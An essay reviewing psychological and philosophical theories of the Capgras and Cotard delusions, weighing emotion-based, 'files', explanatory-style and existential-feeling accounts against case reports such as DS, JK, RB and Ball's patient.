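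Hirstein and Ramachandran were already using the metaphor of files in 1997. They suggested that when a person left the room and came back half an hour later, DS's brain sometimes opened a second file instead of adding to the first. He remembered the earlier meeting, but as a meeting with somebody else. They considered two causes. The emotional response that a familiar face produces may link one meeting to the next, and DS lacked that response. Or he may have had a more basic difficulty in finding what his successive memories of a person had in common, which need not involve emotion.

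The model was a stranger to DS, so he can hardly have expected to feel warmth towards her. This is a serious problem for the version of the emotion theory in which the patient expects a feeling of warmth that doesn't come. It is less serious for the idea that emotion links one meeting with a person to the next, because the response involved could be very slight. Fiacconi and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that seeing a new face once can change the later skin conductance response to it. Hirstein and Ramachandran reported no skin measurements from this test, so we can't tell whether DS's skin responded to the model as her face became familiar.

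A simpler explanation is that DS did not see faces well. When the woman looked four centimetres to one side, he judged her gaze correctly in only 4 of 24 photographs, whereas seven healthy people were right 70% of the time. If he couldn't tell where someone was looking, he might easily have mistaken a change of gaze for a change of face. But he could usually match two photographs of one person when he saw them side by side. He seems to have had more trouble comparing faces he saw at different times, as one would expect if he was bad at linking encounters.

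DS's doubling went beyond other people's faces. He called a photograph of himself with a moustache "another DS", though he had no such doubts when he looked in a mirror. He asked his mother whether she would still love him "if the real DS ever returns". He sometimes identified a photograph of his father correctly, then a few minutes later remembered it as a picture of a man who looked like his father. On rare occasions he claimed that there were two Panamas and two United States.

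Losing a response to faces does not easily explain a belief in a second Panama. Margariti and Kontaxakis proposed in 2006 that delusions of this kind arise from a disorder of the "sense of uniqueness", and *Identification, recognition and misidentification syndromes* (2013) lists this as one of the two usual cognitive explanations, along with a fault in recognising people. We normally assume that there is only one of each person and place, so anyone who looks exactly like George and lives in his house must be George. Someone who no longer assumed this could see the likeness clearly and still not know which George was in front of him.

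The proposal covers people, places and things alike. It also fits a distinction in *Implicit Recognition of Familiar and Unfamiliar Faces in Schizophrenia* between recognition, knowing that one has come across a person before, and identification, knowing who the person is. But it predicts too many doubles. A man who had lost his sense that things are unique should doubt his neighbours, his street and his shoes, whereas most patients believe that only one person or a few have been duplicated. DS had no trouble with most of the people he knew.

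### Neighbours, police and the population of Great Britain

Most of what researchers know about Capgras syndrome comes from single cases that a doctor thought worth publishing, and these have given the syndrome a reputation for violence. Medical records are less selective, though they include only patients whose doctors noticed the delusion and wrote it down. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (2019) describes a search of more than 120,000 patients' records from a mental health service in North London. Two trained raters read the records containing the words "Capgras" or "misidentification" and found 34 clear cases. Six of these patients had been verbally hostile to the supposed impostor, and none was recorded as having attacked anyone.

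Thirty of the 34 patients believed that an impostor had replaced a relative or partner. Seven (20.6%) named other people, and four of these named only other people. In an earlier South London study that used nearly the same method, 21 of 84 patients (25%) named people outside the family, and 12 of them named only such people. Across both studies, about one patient in seven had a Capgras delusion that didn't involve a relative or partner. The emotion theory, in its usual form, doesn't explain why a patient would believe in a double of someone who never aroused any feeling in them.

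The problem is smaller than these figures suggest. "Other people" in the North London study included friends (for two patients), neighbours (two) and doctors or carers (two), all of whom the patients knew. Only "the police" and "the population of Great Britain", each mentioned in one case, are clearly strangers. A theory about familiar people can therefore cover nearly all the North London cases, if the response it relies on extends beyond the family.

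Healthy people in the Lille study responded more to everyday acquaintances than to strangers, so losing that response could probably make a neighbour seem different too. But delusions about neighbours do count against the idea that only the loss of loving feelings needs explaining.

The patients' own reasons support the rival view less than they first seem to. The notes recorded a reason for only 13 of the 34 North London patients. Six said that the impostor looked physically different, and only two mentioned a sense of unfamiliarity. If a missing feeling starts the delusion, one might expect more patients to mention it. Of the other five, two said the person was behaving strangely or was not their usual self, two said the impostor's emotional responses had changed, and one reported a slight difference in personality. So seven of the 13 reasons concerned how the person came across, and six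 concerned their looks.

A physical difference the patient cites as a reason also does not show that the belief began with something he saw. A man who is already sure that his wife is a double will look for differences, and if he looks hard enough he will find some. Patients often settle on something minor, such as the colour of the iris. On either view, the reasons patients give may be a poor guide to what caused the belief.

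Twenty-five of the 34 patients also had other delusions, as did most of the South London patients. Psychologists built the emotion theory largely around people like DS, who seem sensible on most other subjects, but such people are a minority of the Capgras patients seen in psychiatric services. The other delusions are a problem for any theory that traces the syndrome to one narrow fault. Neither a failure to join files nor a missing emotional response explains why someone also believes in a conspiracy, so the finding doesn't favour either theory.

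### Dogs, cypresses and paintings

Delusions about animals and objects also test the theories, because a model of how people recognise human faces doesn't cover them. Islam, Piacentini and colleagues (2015), in *Capgras delusion for animals and inanimate objects in Parkinson's Disease*, describe a 53-year-old woman taking drugs that raise or imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger that people with Parkinson's disease lack. In November 2013 she became convinced that someone had replaced some of the paintings in her house. Over the following days she came to believe that her dogs were different dogs, slightly the wrong colour and with their spots in the wrong places. She also said the cypresses in her garden were younger and smaller than the ones that had been there before.

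She had no idea who would do such a thing and found it very odd. She mentioned colours and spots but couldn't say exactly how the copies differed from the originals. She thought her husband had missed the differences because he only looked superficially. She never doubted him or their son. She recognised faces normally and named all 78 people in a test of famous faces. A low dose of the antipsychotic clozapine reduced her conviction, though she still sometimes felt that things might have been replaced.

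Islam and colleagues suggest that she recognised her dogs and trees but no longer felt that they were familiar, and concluded that they must be copies. An emotion theorist can add, perhaps rightly, that people care about their pets, and often about a garden or a picture they have lived with for years. But she presumably cared about her husband and son at least as much, so if the loss of an expected feeling produces the delusion, she should have taken them for copies first. The emotion theorist therefore has to say that she lost her emotional response to things and animals but kept it for people, which nobody tested by measuring her skin conductance. DS is similarly supposed to have lost the response to faces but kept it for voices.

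The files account does no better here. It can describe her delusion as a failure to connect the dog in front of her with her file on the dog, but it doesn't explain why her files on people were unaffected. Her case shows that the fault need not involve faces, which is consistent with both theories.

In *What is Capgras delusion*, Coltheart and Davies generalize this reply. They distinguish five situations in which patients come to believe in a replacement: meeting a relative, meeting an acquaintance, hearing a familiar voice, seeing a pet, and coming across a possession. In each, the patient believes that something unfamiliar has replaced something familiar. Coltheart and Davies propose that all five are subtypes of one delusion and that the same missing response underlies each.

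This extension is sensible, and it accounts for the neighbours and the cypresses with one mechanism, but it does not cover delusions about strangers. The North London researchers consider treating these as a separate condition with its own cause. This would be odd, because Capgras's own patient, Madame M., believed that doubles had replaced the people of Paris as well as her family. She would then have had two conditions at once, only one of which would be Capgras syndrome.

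### Where the two views disagree

The files account is weakest at explaining why patients usually reject the people closest to them, a pattern that both London studies confirm. A husband uses his file on his wife more than any other, so it should be the easiest to connect with her face. The North London researchers suggest that the risk of misidentifying someone may depend on how rich the patient's idea of that person is, but they don't say why a richer file should be harder to use. The emotion theorist can explain the pattern more simply, because people expect to feel warmth when they see a spouse but not when they see a postman. The files theorist could reply that patients also spend the most time with their families and so have more chances to misidentify them. That may explain some of the pattern, but probably not the cases of patients who live among nurses and other patients and doubt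 only a visiting wife.

JH, the man with Lewy body dementia, provides evidence for both sides. He could say less about celebrities than healthy people could when he saw their faces, but about as much when he saw their names. So he still had the information but had trouble retrieving it from a face, which is close to what a files theorist means by a failure of retrieval. But this left him unsure who was famous, and he did not claim that any of the celebrities were impostors. If failing to get from a face to a file were enough for a Capgras delusion, he should have reported many doubles, but he reported only one.

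His interview also bears on whether emotion comes first. The full delusion came and went, and he did not have it on the day of the tests, yet he said that his wife never "feels the same" to him as she used to. If emotion merely follows from identifying someone, the old feeling should have come back whenever he accepted that she was his wife. It didn't, which suggests that the change in feeling persisted while the belief came and went. This is one remark by a man with dementia, and a feeling of strangeness might linger for a while after a belief has gone. But DS's father noticed something similar during a week when his son accepted him in name only.

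On balance, emotion is probably not just a by-product of identifying people. The missing response to famous faces in the patients of 1997 also counts against that view, though the case of the man who doubted only his son does not. It is still quite possible that an emotional response helps to connect a face with a file. That would explain why DS took one stranger for several people and why Madame M.'s doubles had doubles, which the older theory explains badly.

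Two experiments would help settle this. One is to repeat DS's test with other Capgras patients while recording their skin conductance. If emotion links one meeting to the next, patients who mistake one unfamiliar woman for several should show no change in response as her face becomes familiar, and patients who don't should show the normal change. The other, which the North London researchers propose, is to measure responses to familiar faces in patients who believe in doubles only of people they don't know. If the emotion theory applies only to familiar people, these patients should respond normally. In the two London studies combined, at most 16 of 118 patients could have qualified for this second experiment, and probably far fewer, since many of the 16 may have named friends or neighbours.

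## Cotard syndrome as a loss of emotion

A man who feels nothing when he sees his wife may come to doubt that she is his wife, but he has no obvious reason to think that he is dead. Yet some patients have believed both, and in the early 1990s psychologists began to look for a common cause. Andrew Young, who had helped develop the theory of the missing response, proposed with Katharine Leafhead and other colleagues that patients with the two syndromes have much the same strange experience but explain it differently. V. S. Ramachandran, who had tested DS, thought instead that Cotard patients have lost much more than Capgras patients and no longer respond emotionally to anything they perceive.

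### Blaming the world or oneself

*Delusions and attentional bias* (Leafhead, 1997) describes the reasoning behind the first proposal. People and places seem unfamiliar or unreal to the patient, and he no longer feels much in response to them, so he looks for a cause. His explanation depends on his habits in explaining events, which psychologists call an explanatory or attributional style. Earlier studies had found that depressed people tend to blame themselves when something goes wrong, while people with persecutory delusions tend to blame others. A suspicious man therefore mistakes a change in himself for a change in his wife and decides that she is an impostor. A depressed man correctly concludes that he has changed, but exaggerates the change and decides that he has died.

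Young's group had several reasons to think the underlying experience was similar. Patients with either delusion did badly on memory tests for faces and buildings. One man, WI, came to believe he was dead after damage to the right side of his brain and to both frontal lobes, a pattern doctors had also seen in Capgras patients. Cotard patients also often said they must be dead because they felt nothing inside.

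Leafhead examined four more people with the Cotard delusion, which she defined as only the belief that one is dead. She showed them fifty strangers' faces for three seconds each, then asked them to pick the face they had seen from each of fifty pairs. Guessing would give a score of about 25 out of 50. They scored between 30 and 39, which is below the average for patients with damage to the right half of the brain. In the same test with words, they scored between 39 and 45.

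These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the test measures memory for strangers' faces, while the theory concerns the emotional response to familiar ones. A patient could do badly on the test and still feel warmly towards his wife. One of the four, a woman of 29 called JK, took the test three times over about two years. She scored in the bottom 5% or so for her age each time, including the last, when she no longer thought she was dead. Over the same period, her score on a depression questionnaire, on which 10 or more suggests a problem, fell from 17 to 6. This pattern is what we would expect if the belief depends on mood as well as on a strange experience, although JK may always have been bad at remembering faces.

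### Patients who had both beliefs

If mood determines how a patient explains the experience, someone who stops being depressed and becomes suspicious should stop thinking he is dead and start thinking that people he knows are impostors. Wright, Young and Hellawell (1993), in *Sequential Cotard and Capgras Delusions*, described a man, KH, who fits this prediction well. He had the Cotard delusion when he was depressed and the Capgras delusion when he had delusions of persecution. But they proposed the hypothesis to explain his case, so his case isn't an independent test of it.

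Other patients have had the two delusions in turn. *Cotard and Capgras Syndrome in a Patient with Treatment-Resistant Schizophrenia* (Revilla, Aliaga and Lozano-Vargas, 2021) describes a 23-year-old man who had Cotard syndrome first and developed Capgras syndrome later. This sequence suggests that the two are related, but it supports this theory only if the patient's mood changed along with the belief.

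JK's beliefs shifted from herself towards her family, but her mood did not change much. While she was sure that she was dead, she also doubted that her mother existed. Later, when she only suspected that she had died, she said that her mother and brother had changed and were no longer the people they had been. This is close to a Capgras delusion, and Leafhead reasonably took it as a sign that the delusions are related. But JK was clearly depressed at that point. Her depression score was still 14, and her anxiety score had fallen only from 15 to 14.

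A few patients hold both beliefs at once. *Capgras' and Cotard's Delusions Associated With a Particular Pattern of Cerebral Activity* (Mouaffak, Lavaud and colleagues, 2014) describes Mr A, a severely depressed man of 72 who had also become very suspicious of his family and friends. He said that actors had replaced his relatives, that his own body had vanished, and that the devil had put a younger one in its place. He had both moods the theory requires. But for the theory to explain his beliefs, he must have blamed other people for one part of his experience and himself for another, and he blamed the devil for what had happened to his body. His claim about his body is also a claim about a replacement, so the two delusions are hard to separate.

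### Tests of explanatory style

McKay and Cipolotti (2007) reported the first direct test in *Attributional style in a case of Cotard delusion*. They gave a questionnaire to LU, a 24-year-old woman with the delusion, and to ten healthy people. It measures whether people attribute events to themselves, other people or circumstances. LU named herself as the cause significantly more often than the healthy people did, both overall and for bad events in particular.

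Young and Leafhead predicted this result, but LU is one patient, and the comparison group was healthy. The result therefore doesn't show that she blamed herself more than a depressed person without the delusion would. It also doesn't show whether the self-blame or the delusion came first, since believing that one has died might well change how one explains other misfortunes. Another Cotard patient, D.R., tended to blame outside causes, so a habit of self-blame may not be necessary for the delusion.

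Depression may not be necessary either. *Cotard's Syndrome in a Patient With Paranoid Schizophrenia* (Tsuladze and Sulaberidze, 2025) describes a middle-aged woman who had a Cotard delusion but no symptoms of depression. On Young and Leafhead's account, a paranoid patient who isn't depressed should be more likely to see impostors. She might have had a self-blaming style for some other reason, but the theory relied on depression to explain that style.

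JA, another of Leafhead's patients, raises a different difficulty. She was 56 and became depressed after a minor bowel operation. For a couple of days she felt as if she were dead. She also said that her hands and feet were dead and that she could smell something rotting inside her. While still very depressed, she kept saying of the surgeon and the medical staff, "They've done this to me." She thought that her own body had changed and that other people were responsible.

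Young and Leafhead's account conflates where a patient locates a change with what he thinks caused it. To conclude "I am dead" rather than "she is an impostor", a patient has to locate the change in himself, but he need not think he caused it. A man who believes his surgeon killed him, for example, locates the change in himself but blames someone else. LU's questionnaire asked about causes, so it did not quite test the step that matters, which is locating the change in oneself. D.R.'s answers are less damaging to the account for the same reason.

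Leafhead herself thought the theory left a very large gap. A depressed person who decides that something is wrong with him could conclude that he has a brain tumour or bad eyesight, and the theory doesn't explain why he would conclude that he is dead. She found the step from blaming the world to believing in an impostor much shorter. She also pointed out that the delusion might be the cause rather than the effect, since believing that one has died could make a person depressed and make the world seem strange.

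### Cut off from everything

Ramachandran's proposal could close this gap by attributing a more extreme experience to the patient. In *The Unbearable Likeness of Being*, a chapter of a popular book he wrote with Sandra Blakeslee in 1998, he calls Cotard syndrome an exaggerated form of Capgras syndrome. He suggests that perhaps all the senses, not only the face areas, have lost their connection to the limbic system, so nothing the patient sees, hears, touches or smells produces any emotion. He compares this state to death, and supposes that the patient does too. He predicted that Cotard patients would show no skin conductance response to anything in the outside world.

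Gerrans (2000), in *Refining the explanation of Cotard's delusion*, worked out a similar idea. Young and Leafhead had started from a fault in recognising faces, but Gerrans traced the delusion to extreme depression, which he thought could suppress feeling altogether. The patient's thoughts, as well as what she perceives, would then stop mattering to her. She would register events without caring about any of them, and would come to describe her own body as one more object in a lifeless universe. (Gerrans has since replaced this with an account based on how the brain regulates the body.)

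This account explains why Cotard syndrome so often accompanies severe depression, which commonly dulls feeling, and why some patients deny the world as well as themselves. It also doesn't have to assume a special explanatory style, because in this version the two groups of patients have different experiences to explain.

However, this explanation fits badly with an answer Ramachandran gives a page earlier. A young neurologist had asked him about people who lose both amygdalas through disease, surgery or an accident. Their skin does not respond to anything emotional, yet they do not take their relatives for impostors. Ramachandran suggested that these people have no normal emotional responses left for comparison, so they do not notice that anything is missing. DS noticed because he responded normally to everything except faces.

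If that is right, a Cotard patient who has lost all emotional response should not notice anything missing either, and so should have nothing strange to explain. Ramachandran could reply that Cotard patients remember how the world used to feel, but people who lose their amygdalas in an accident presumably remember this too. He doesn't mention any of them claiming to be dead, although they seem to have the loss that, on his account, should produce that claim.

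The evidence from brain scans is inconclusive. Billon cites a 2007 survey of 35 cases in which structural scans did not clearly show the expected disconnection, but regions can stop working together without damage that a structural scan would detect. One group of researchers has suggested that something like this happens in depersonalisation, when the frontal lobes suppress the amygdala.

### Frightened, guilty and sometimes euphoric

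A simpler test of the idea of a total loss is whether people who say they are dead show any emotion. In *Cotard delusion, emotional experience and depersonalisation*, Davies and Coltheart (2022) searched published cases and found many patients whom doctors had described as anxious, frightened, guilty, distressed, worried or euphoric. In *And then a Plank in Reason, broke,* a blog post about the review, Neurocritic (2022) counts twelve such case reports and adds despair, irritability, sadness and aggression to the list.

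Older figures are consistent with this. *Cotard's Syndrome in a Patient with Schizophrenia* reports that, in Berrios and Luque's hundred cases, 65% of patients had anxiety and 63% felt guilty. These figures include patients who did not say they were dead, but it would be odd if those who did were all among the calm minority.

RB, a man of 61, was convinced that he was dead when Leafhead visited him. He kept looking at the clock on the ward because he thought it should have stopped when he died, and he became extremely anxious and frustrated that it had not. He could not sit still, and paced beside his bed for more than an hour. The timing matters because case reports often cover weeks or months, so a patient described as both frightened and convinced that he was dead might not have been both at once. JK was frightened too, and felt guilty about having claimed social security benefits, because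 she thought a dead woman was not entitled to them.

Davies and Coltheart conclude that the idea of being dead cannot come from a complete absence of emotional response. They suggest that in at least some patients it comes from depersonalisation or derealisation instead. Their negative conclusion is sound, and it rules out Gerrans's early version of the theory, in which nothing the patient perceives or thinks about arouses any feeling.

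Ramachandran could reply that his version disconnects only the senses from emotion. A patient might then still feel guilty about something she remembered, because a memory doesn't come in through the eyes or ears. This would account for much of the guilt, but it explains RB's reaction to the clock poorly. Ramachandran would have to say that the sight of the clock left RB cold and only the thought of it upset him. Nobody could tell by watching RB whether he was reacting to the sight or the thought.

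The review does not rule out a partial or selective loss of emotion. A person can be terrified and still feel no warmth towards anyone. Leafhead's patient MB, a woman of 59, complained that she had lost all feeling, and said several times that she felt nothing when she cuddled her granddaughter. She could not fill in the questionnaire about anxiety and depression because, she said, she was neither happy nor sad. Yet she wrung her hands or sat hunched with her arms around herself, and looked anxious throughout. Perhaps she was anxious without feeling it, or perhaps she felt it, but the loss of affection and pleasure mattered so much more to her that she described it as a loss of all feeling. Cotard's melancholic patients, who complained that they no longer loved anyone, were also in anguish.

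Young and Leafhead's version is therefore still possible, since it needs only a weaker response to familiar people and places. But a partial loss of emotion makes the belief harder to explain. Ramachandran's idea was attractive because death would account for feeling nothing at all. It accounts much less well for feeling terror and guilt but no affection, since the dead presumably don't feel fear either. A patient who expects damnation might find that fear without affection matches what he thought death would be like. RB once said that he was "somewhere in between Heaven and Hell", and many of Cotard's patients thought they were damned. But this cannot explain the belief in patients who expect nothing after death.

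### From feeling nothing to being nothing

Billon argues that even if some patients did lose all emotion, this would not explain most of what they say. A strange experience can lead to a belief in two ways. A man with stomach pain may accept that something is wrong with his stomach, because that is how it feels. Or he may decide that he forgot to take his painkillers, because that would explain the pain. Billon thinks that neither way would lead from a lack of emotion to the belief that one is dead, has no thoughts, or does not exist.

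A stomach pain feels as if it is in the stomach, but feeling no emotion doesn't in the same way feel like being dead or having no thoughts. Emotions are only one kind of mental state, and as far as anyone knows, people can still see, remember, want and believe without them. Death is also a poor explanation for a lack of emotion. It is hard to think of anything a patient might believe that would make it reasonable to go from "I have no emotions" to "I must be dead". It is even harder to see how he could reasonably conclude that he doesn't exist, since he has to exist to lack emotions.

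Billon allows that a loss of emotion might explain denials of the body. On some theories, emotions consist largely of feelings in the body, such as a pounding heart or a tight chest. If those feelings disappeared, part of the body might seem to have gone too. But this would not explain patients' claims that they are dead, have no thoughts or do not exist.

The objection is very strong for "I do not think" and "I do not exist", but less convincing for "I am dead", because patients do seem to make the inference that Billon finds so implausible. Leafhead reports that they often give their lack of proper feelings as evidence that they are dead. The inference doesn't have to be good to explain the delusion.

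We still need to know what these patients mean by "feelings". The young woman in Mexico City said she did not exist because she could not feel herself, which is not a complaint about emotion. MB said she had no emotions, but also that she was not aware of being there. If "I feel nothing" includes complaints like these, patients may be reasoning from a much larger loss than the one Young, Ramachandran and Gerrans described.

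A defender of the emotion theories can reply that patients speak loosely. When patients say they don't think, they may mean only that they have no emotions, or no thoughts they can feel in their bodies. When they say they don't exist, they may mean that they have no bodily existence, as Gerrans suggested in his early work. The emotion theories could explain these more modest claims.

Some patients do not mean this, however. Billon cites patients who say that they have no memories, no imagination, or even no visual experience, none of which is especially emotional. Others deny existing while insisting that their bodies are still there, which conflicts with Gerrans's suggestion that patients deny their material existence. Lætitia, a patient of the French psychologist Pierre Janet, reasoned that she could not be dead, because her heart was beating, but that she was not alive either, because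 her person had disappeared. She called herself "a body without a soul" and found this "more complicated than the Holy Trinity". Another of Janet's patients said, "It seems to me that I only have a material existence."

Both spoke more cautiously than the patients who flatly say "I do not exist", and Lætitia found her own claims baffling. They may have been closer to depersonalisation than to a settled delusion. They may also have meant something looser, for example that they no longer felt like the people they used to be. But Lætitia could hardly have meant that she had no body, since she gave her heartbeat as proof that she wasn't dead.

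## Both syndromes as a change in the background sense of reality

The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe agrees that Cotard patients have lost feelings of some kind, but he doesn't think the important ones are emotions. Emotions such as fear and love are usually about something in particular. People also say that they feel at home in the world, separate from it, or not quite there, and these feelings concern their relation to the world as a whole. Ratcliffe called them existential feelings in a 2005 article, which has since appeared in Portuguese as *O sentimento de ser* (Ratcliffe, 2023). He gathered examples by searching Google for "the feeling of being" and reading the first fifty results, some of which were too specific to count, such as the feeling of being on Brighton beach on a hot summer's day.

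Ratcliffe claims that such feelings make up our sense that there is a world and that we are in it. If they change, a person's experience of everything changes, so it would be a mistake to look for the fault in any single perception.

### Cold snow and a cold hand

Ratcliffe also holds that existential feelings are bodily, and he uses touch to show how a bodily feeling can be about something outside the body. When we pick up a snowball, we feel that the snow is cold. After a few seconds the cold turns into an ache, and now we feel the hand. The feeling was in the hand all along, but at first it was a feeling of the snow. In the same way, he holds, an existential feeling is a bodily state through which we experience the world as a whole as near or distant, real or unreal.

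Ratcliffe later described existential feelings as a sense of what kinds of things are possible. *A critical examination of existential feeling* (Saarinen, 2018) explains that a person who gives up one hope can still hope for something else, whereas someone who has lost the possibility of hope cannot hope for anything. This distinction helps explain the frightened patients whom the emotion theories have difficulty explaining. RB, who paced beside his bed convinced that he was dead, may have lost any sense of belonging among other people but kept the sense that something could threaten him. The disadvantage is that Ratcliffe could choose the missing possibilities to suit almost any patient.

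Saarinen doubts that we feel all these possibilities. If we can fear something only against a felt background of possible threat, then a man reading quietly at home must be feeling that the world could threaten him, and also that it could please, provoke or sadden him. Ratcliffe answers that we seldom notice existential feelings until they shift. That may be true, but then much of the evidence for them has to come from people in whom they have shifted, such as psychiatric patients.

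### Heidegger and the two syndromes

Ratcliffe takes the idea of such a background from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who denied that we first perceive a neutral world and then colour it with our moods. Fingerhut and Marienberg, in *How it Feels to Be Alive*, quote his claim that a mood "makes it possible first of all to direct oneself towards something". In everyday life we have a practical hold on things because they matter to what we are doing. In the mood Heidegger called angst, we lose this hold completely, and he called what remains "the nothing". Ratcliffe thinks Heidegger considered too few moods and said too little about the body. He also avoids the word "mood" because in English it can mean a passing bad temper.

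In a 2010 chapter that Billon quotes, Ratcliffe suggests that Cotard patients undergo something like Heidegger's angst. For them, "the possibility of anything appearing as 'real' is absent from experience", so their complaint is not about particular objects looking fake. A patient who no longer feels part of the world says that he is dead. Fingerhut and Marienberg mention a 42-year-old woman whose description fits this reading. Her village in the Alps seemed empty of people, its houses and landscape lifeless and grey, and she felt lifeless, powerless and outside the world. On Young and Leafhead's theory, she would have to locate the change either in herself or in the village, but on Ratcliffe's she needn't choose, because the relation between them has changed.

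Ratcliffe's account of Capgras syndrome still includes the missing response to known faces but gives it a larger role. In *Interpreting delusions* (Ratcliffe, 2004), he proposed that we normally experience the world with a feeling of familiarity, which is part of our sense of reality. On this view, both syndromes disturb that feeling. The usual account holds that a man with Capgras syndrome recognises his wife and then does not feel the warmth he expected. Ratcliffe thinks the feeling contributes to the recognition itself.

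In 2005 Ratcliffe still allowed that the patient has to interpret a strange experience, perhaps with faulty reasoning, before concluding that someone is an impostor. He went further in *The Phenomenological Role of Affect in the Capgras Delusion* (Ratcliffe, 2008), where he argued that "this is an impostor" can be part of the experience. Seeing someone close to us partly consists in sensing how we might interact with her, and this helps make her the particular person she is for us. If a man's wife looks the same but he senses none of this, he may simply see her as a woman who looks like his wife but isn't.

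### Ball's patient

The best evidence that people have a sense of reality they can lose comes from derealisation. *The psychopathology of metaphysics* (Billon, 2024) recounts a case that the doctor Benjamin Ball described in the early 1880s. In July 1874, a man suddenly began to find everything odd. He said that objects kept "the same forms and colors" and behaved as usual, yet the whole world seemed to him like a gigantic hallucination. Five years later, he began to feel that he himself was diminishing and disappearing, until only an empty body remained.

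The patient explained that he could not tell from the way he saw things what they were or whether they existed, "hence the doubt". Ball called him a "metaphysician doubter" and remarked that, unlike Descartes, the patient could not get as far as "I think, therefore I am". Doctors soon found many similar patients. One doctor, Hesnard, checked whether his patients had picked up their ideas from philosophy, and found that none had.

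Billon (2022) collects more of these reports in *The Sense of Existence*. One patient recognised objects by their shape, colour and light, but said "they seem somewhere else, not around me". Another used a pin to come back to reality, and the pain helped for a moment.

These patients may lack a feeling that other people have, or derealisation might add a feeling of unreality to experiences that had no feeling of reality before. Billon rejects the second possibility because patients typically complain of having lost something. Their complaints are some evidence against it, but people can also describe gaining a feeling as a loss, as when they become anxious and say they have lost their calm.

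### What a sense of reality could be

Philosophers disagree about what the patients have lost, if they have lost anything. The sense of reality may be part of perceiving anything. David Hume thought that conceiving of a thing is the same as conceiving of it as existing. If the same is true of seeing, the condition of Ball's patient should have been impossible, because he could not have seen a chair without its seeming to exist.

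Other philosophers identify the sense of reality with some feature of perception that could vary. For example, when we look at a cube, we expect it to have a back. When we look at a painting of Saint George and the dragon, the frame seems to be in the same space as us, but the dragon doesn't. When we push a table, we feel it resist. If the sense of reality is one of these features, someone who finds things unreal should have trouble perceiving depth, distance or effort.

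Some patients do say that objects look flat or far away, but Billon points out that doctors and experimenters who looked for matching sensory or motor impairments found none. Conversely, the physicist Ernst Mach lost much of the sense of effort in his limbs after a stroke in 1898, but he did not describe the world as less real. Patients also complain that their own pains and feelings seem unreal, although a pain has no hidden side to expect.

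These findings count against the idea that the patients perceive space badly. They count less against the idea that things look different to them, since a person might judge every distance correctly and still feel that nothing was really there. Miyazono (2021) defends a view of this kind in *Visual Experiences without Presentational Phenomenology*. Visual experience usually presents objects as being there before us, and some philosophers hold that it must. Miyazono argues that people with derealisation have lost this feature of ordinary seeing but still see, and that seeing therefore does not require it.

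The sense of reality may instead be a separate feeling that accompanies perception. Dokic and Martin (2017) compare it to metacognitive feelings, which concern our own mental states, such as the feeling of knowing a name one can't yet recall. If this is right, people should be able to see normally while nothing feels real, and to feel that something is real without perceiving it. Both seem to happen. Ball's patient saw normally and found the world unreal. William James described people who suddenly feel that someone is in the room, in a definite place and facing a definite way, though they don't see, hear or touch anyone.

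The idea of a separate feeling fits these cases best, but it doesn't yet explain much. Billon asks what would make it a feeling of reality rather than, say, of beauty. Pointing out that people who have the feeling tend to call things real is not enough, since the feeling was supposed to explain that tendency.

The third possibility is that the sense of reality is a judgement. Katalin Farkas, another philosopher, has argued that it ultimately depends on everything a person believes. If so, someone who sees normally but finds things unreal should have unusual beliefs about what exists. Most people with derealisation have no such beliefs, and tests of their thinking have found at most slight problems with attention. Ball's patient did come to doubt, but he said this was because of how things looked.

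Ratcliffe's theory is closest to Dokic's, but in Ratcliffe's theory an existential feeling is a background to all perception and does not attach to one object at a time. If he is right, everything should seem unreal at once, yet Billon notes that some patients complain only about parts of the world around them. Ratcliffe also groups existential feelings by their role in experience and allows that the biology behind them may vary. A case like Mach's therefore can't refute him, and it is unclear what would count as evidence against the bodily side of his theory.

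### Seen, imagined and unreal

Philosophers have tried to identify the feeling that perceived things are present by contrasting perception with pictures, imagination, dreams, derealisation and virtual reality (Dokic, 2024, *The Feelings of Presence Reality and Virtuality*). These contrasts may not all identify the same feeling. The contrast with imagination matters most here because the brain has to tell what we see from what we only imagine. Derealisation might be a failure of that ability.

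Teng proposes a mechanism that would make this possible. Perception usually has a force that inclines us to believe what we see. Teng argues that this force is a separate state, which arises when the brain monitors its own processes. If this monitoring misclassified seeing as imagining, the visible world might seem imaginary.

However, telling whether something is seen or imagined is probably a different ability from sensing that it is real. Suppose an experimenter asks people whether a faint pattern was on a screen or only in their minds. Someone with derealisation could answer correctly every time, because he knows when he is seeing something, and still find the screen, the pattern and the experimenter unreal. Vividness does not explain the sense of reality either. Billon mentions mental images that are extremely vivid, precise and involuntary but do not seem real, and much fainter hallucinations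 that do seem real. So an experiment on how the brain separates seen from imagined patterns could explain how people work out where an image came from without explaining why the world feels real.

*The Sense of Reality in Consciousness Science* divides the sense of reality into six parts, including felt presence, the coherence of what one perceives and the guidance of action. This division fits Ball's patient quite well. The world remained coherent to him, since things still behaved normally, but it no longer felt present.

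### Existing and existing in the world

Billon's main objection to Ratcliffe concerns patients who say "I do not exist". Ratcliffe describes a loss of the sense of existing in the world, and Billon thinks this could never justify the belief that one does not exist at all. He illustrates this with Descartes's story of an evil genius who deceives a man about everything. If the man discovered the deception, he would have to accept that the world was unreal and that he had never existed in it, but he would have no reason to doubt that he existed.

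Ratcliffe might reply that patients who say "I do not exist" mean only that they no longer feel part of the world. Billon answers that some patients distinguish the two claims. One of Cotard's patients denied that the world existed but not that she did. Ball's patient found the world strange for five years before he began to feel that he was disappearing, whereas the two complaints should have begun together if they meant the same thing.

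The account given by Ball's patient is open to doubt, however, because he was looking back over several years and because derealisation without depersonalisation is so rare that researchers dispute whether it occurs. In *The Sense of Existence*, Billon takes this rarity as limited support for the idea that our sense that outer things are real depends on our sense that we ourselves are. If that idea is right, nobody should lose the sense that the world is real five years before losing the sense that he himself is. To the extent that the case counts against Ratcliffe, it is therefore also a problem for Billon's later view.

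Ratcliffe has a better reply, based on what he wrote about doubt in 2005. We can entertain the thought that the world does not exist, as Descartes did, but we keep the background feeling that we are really here while we think it. The evil genius story therefore shows what follows from a belief about the world, but not what it would be like to lose that feeling or what someone who had lost it would say.

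This weakens Billon's argument, but Ratcliffe still has to explain why patients say "I do not exist" when "Nothing is real" would describe the loss at least as well. The patient who told his doctor "You are talking to yourself in me" seems not to have doubted that the doctor existed. Billon thinks that such patients have lost the mineness of their experiences, the feature that makes an experience seem to belong to the person having it.

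### One wife in a changed world

Capgras syndrome raises a different problem, because a change in a man's whole way of being in the world ought to affect his experience of more than his wife. Ratcliffe points out that many Capgras patients report a more general sense of unfamiliarity or unreality. Even a general change would be most noticeable with a spouse, like the loss of the glow that Hirstein and Ramachandran described.

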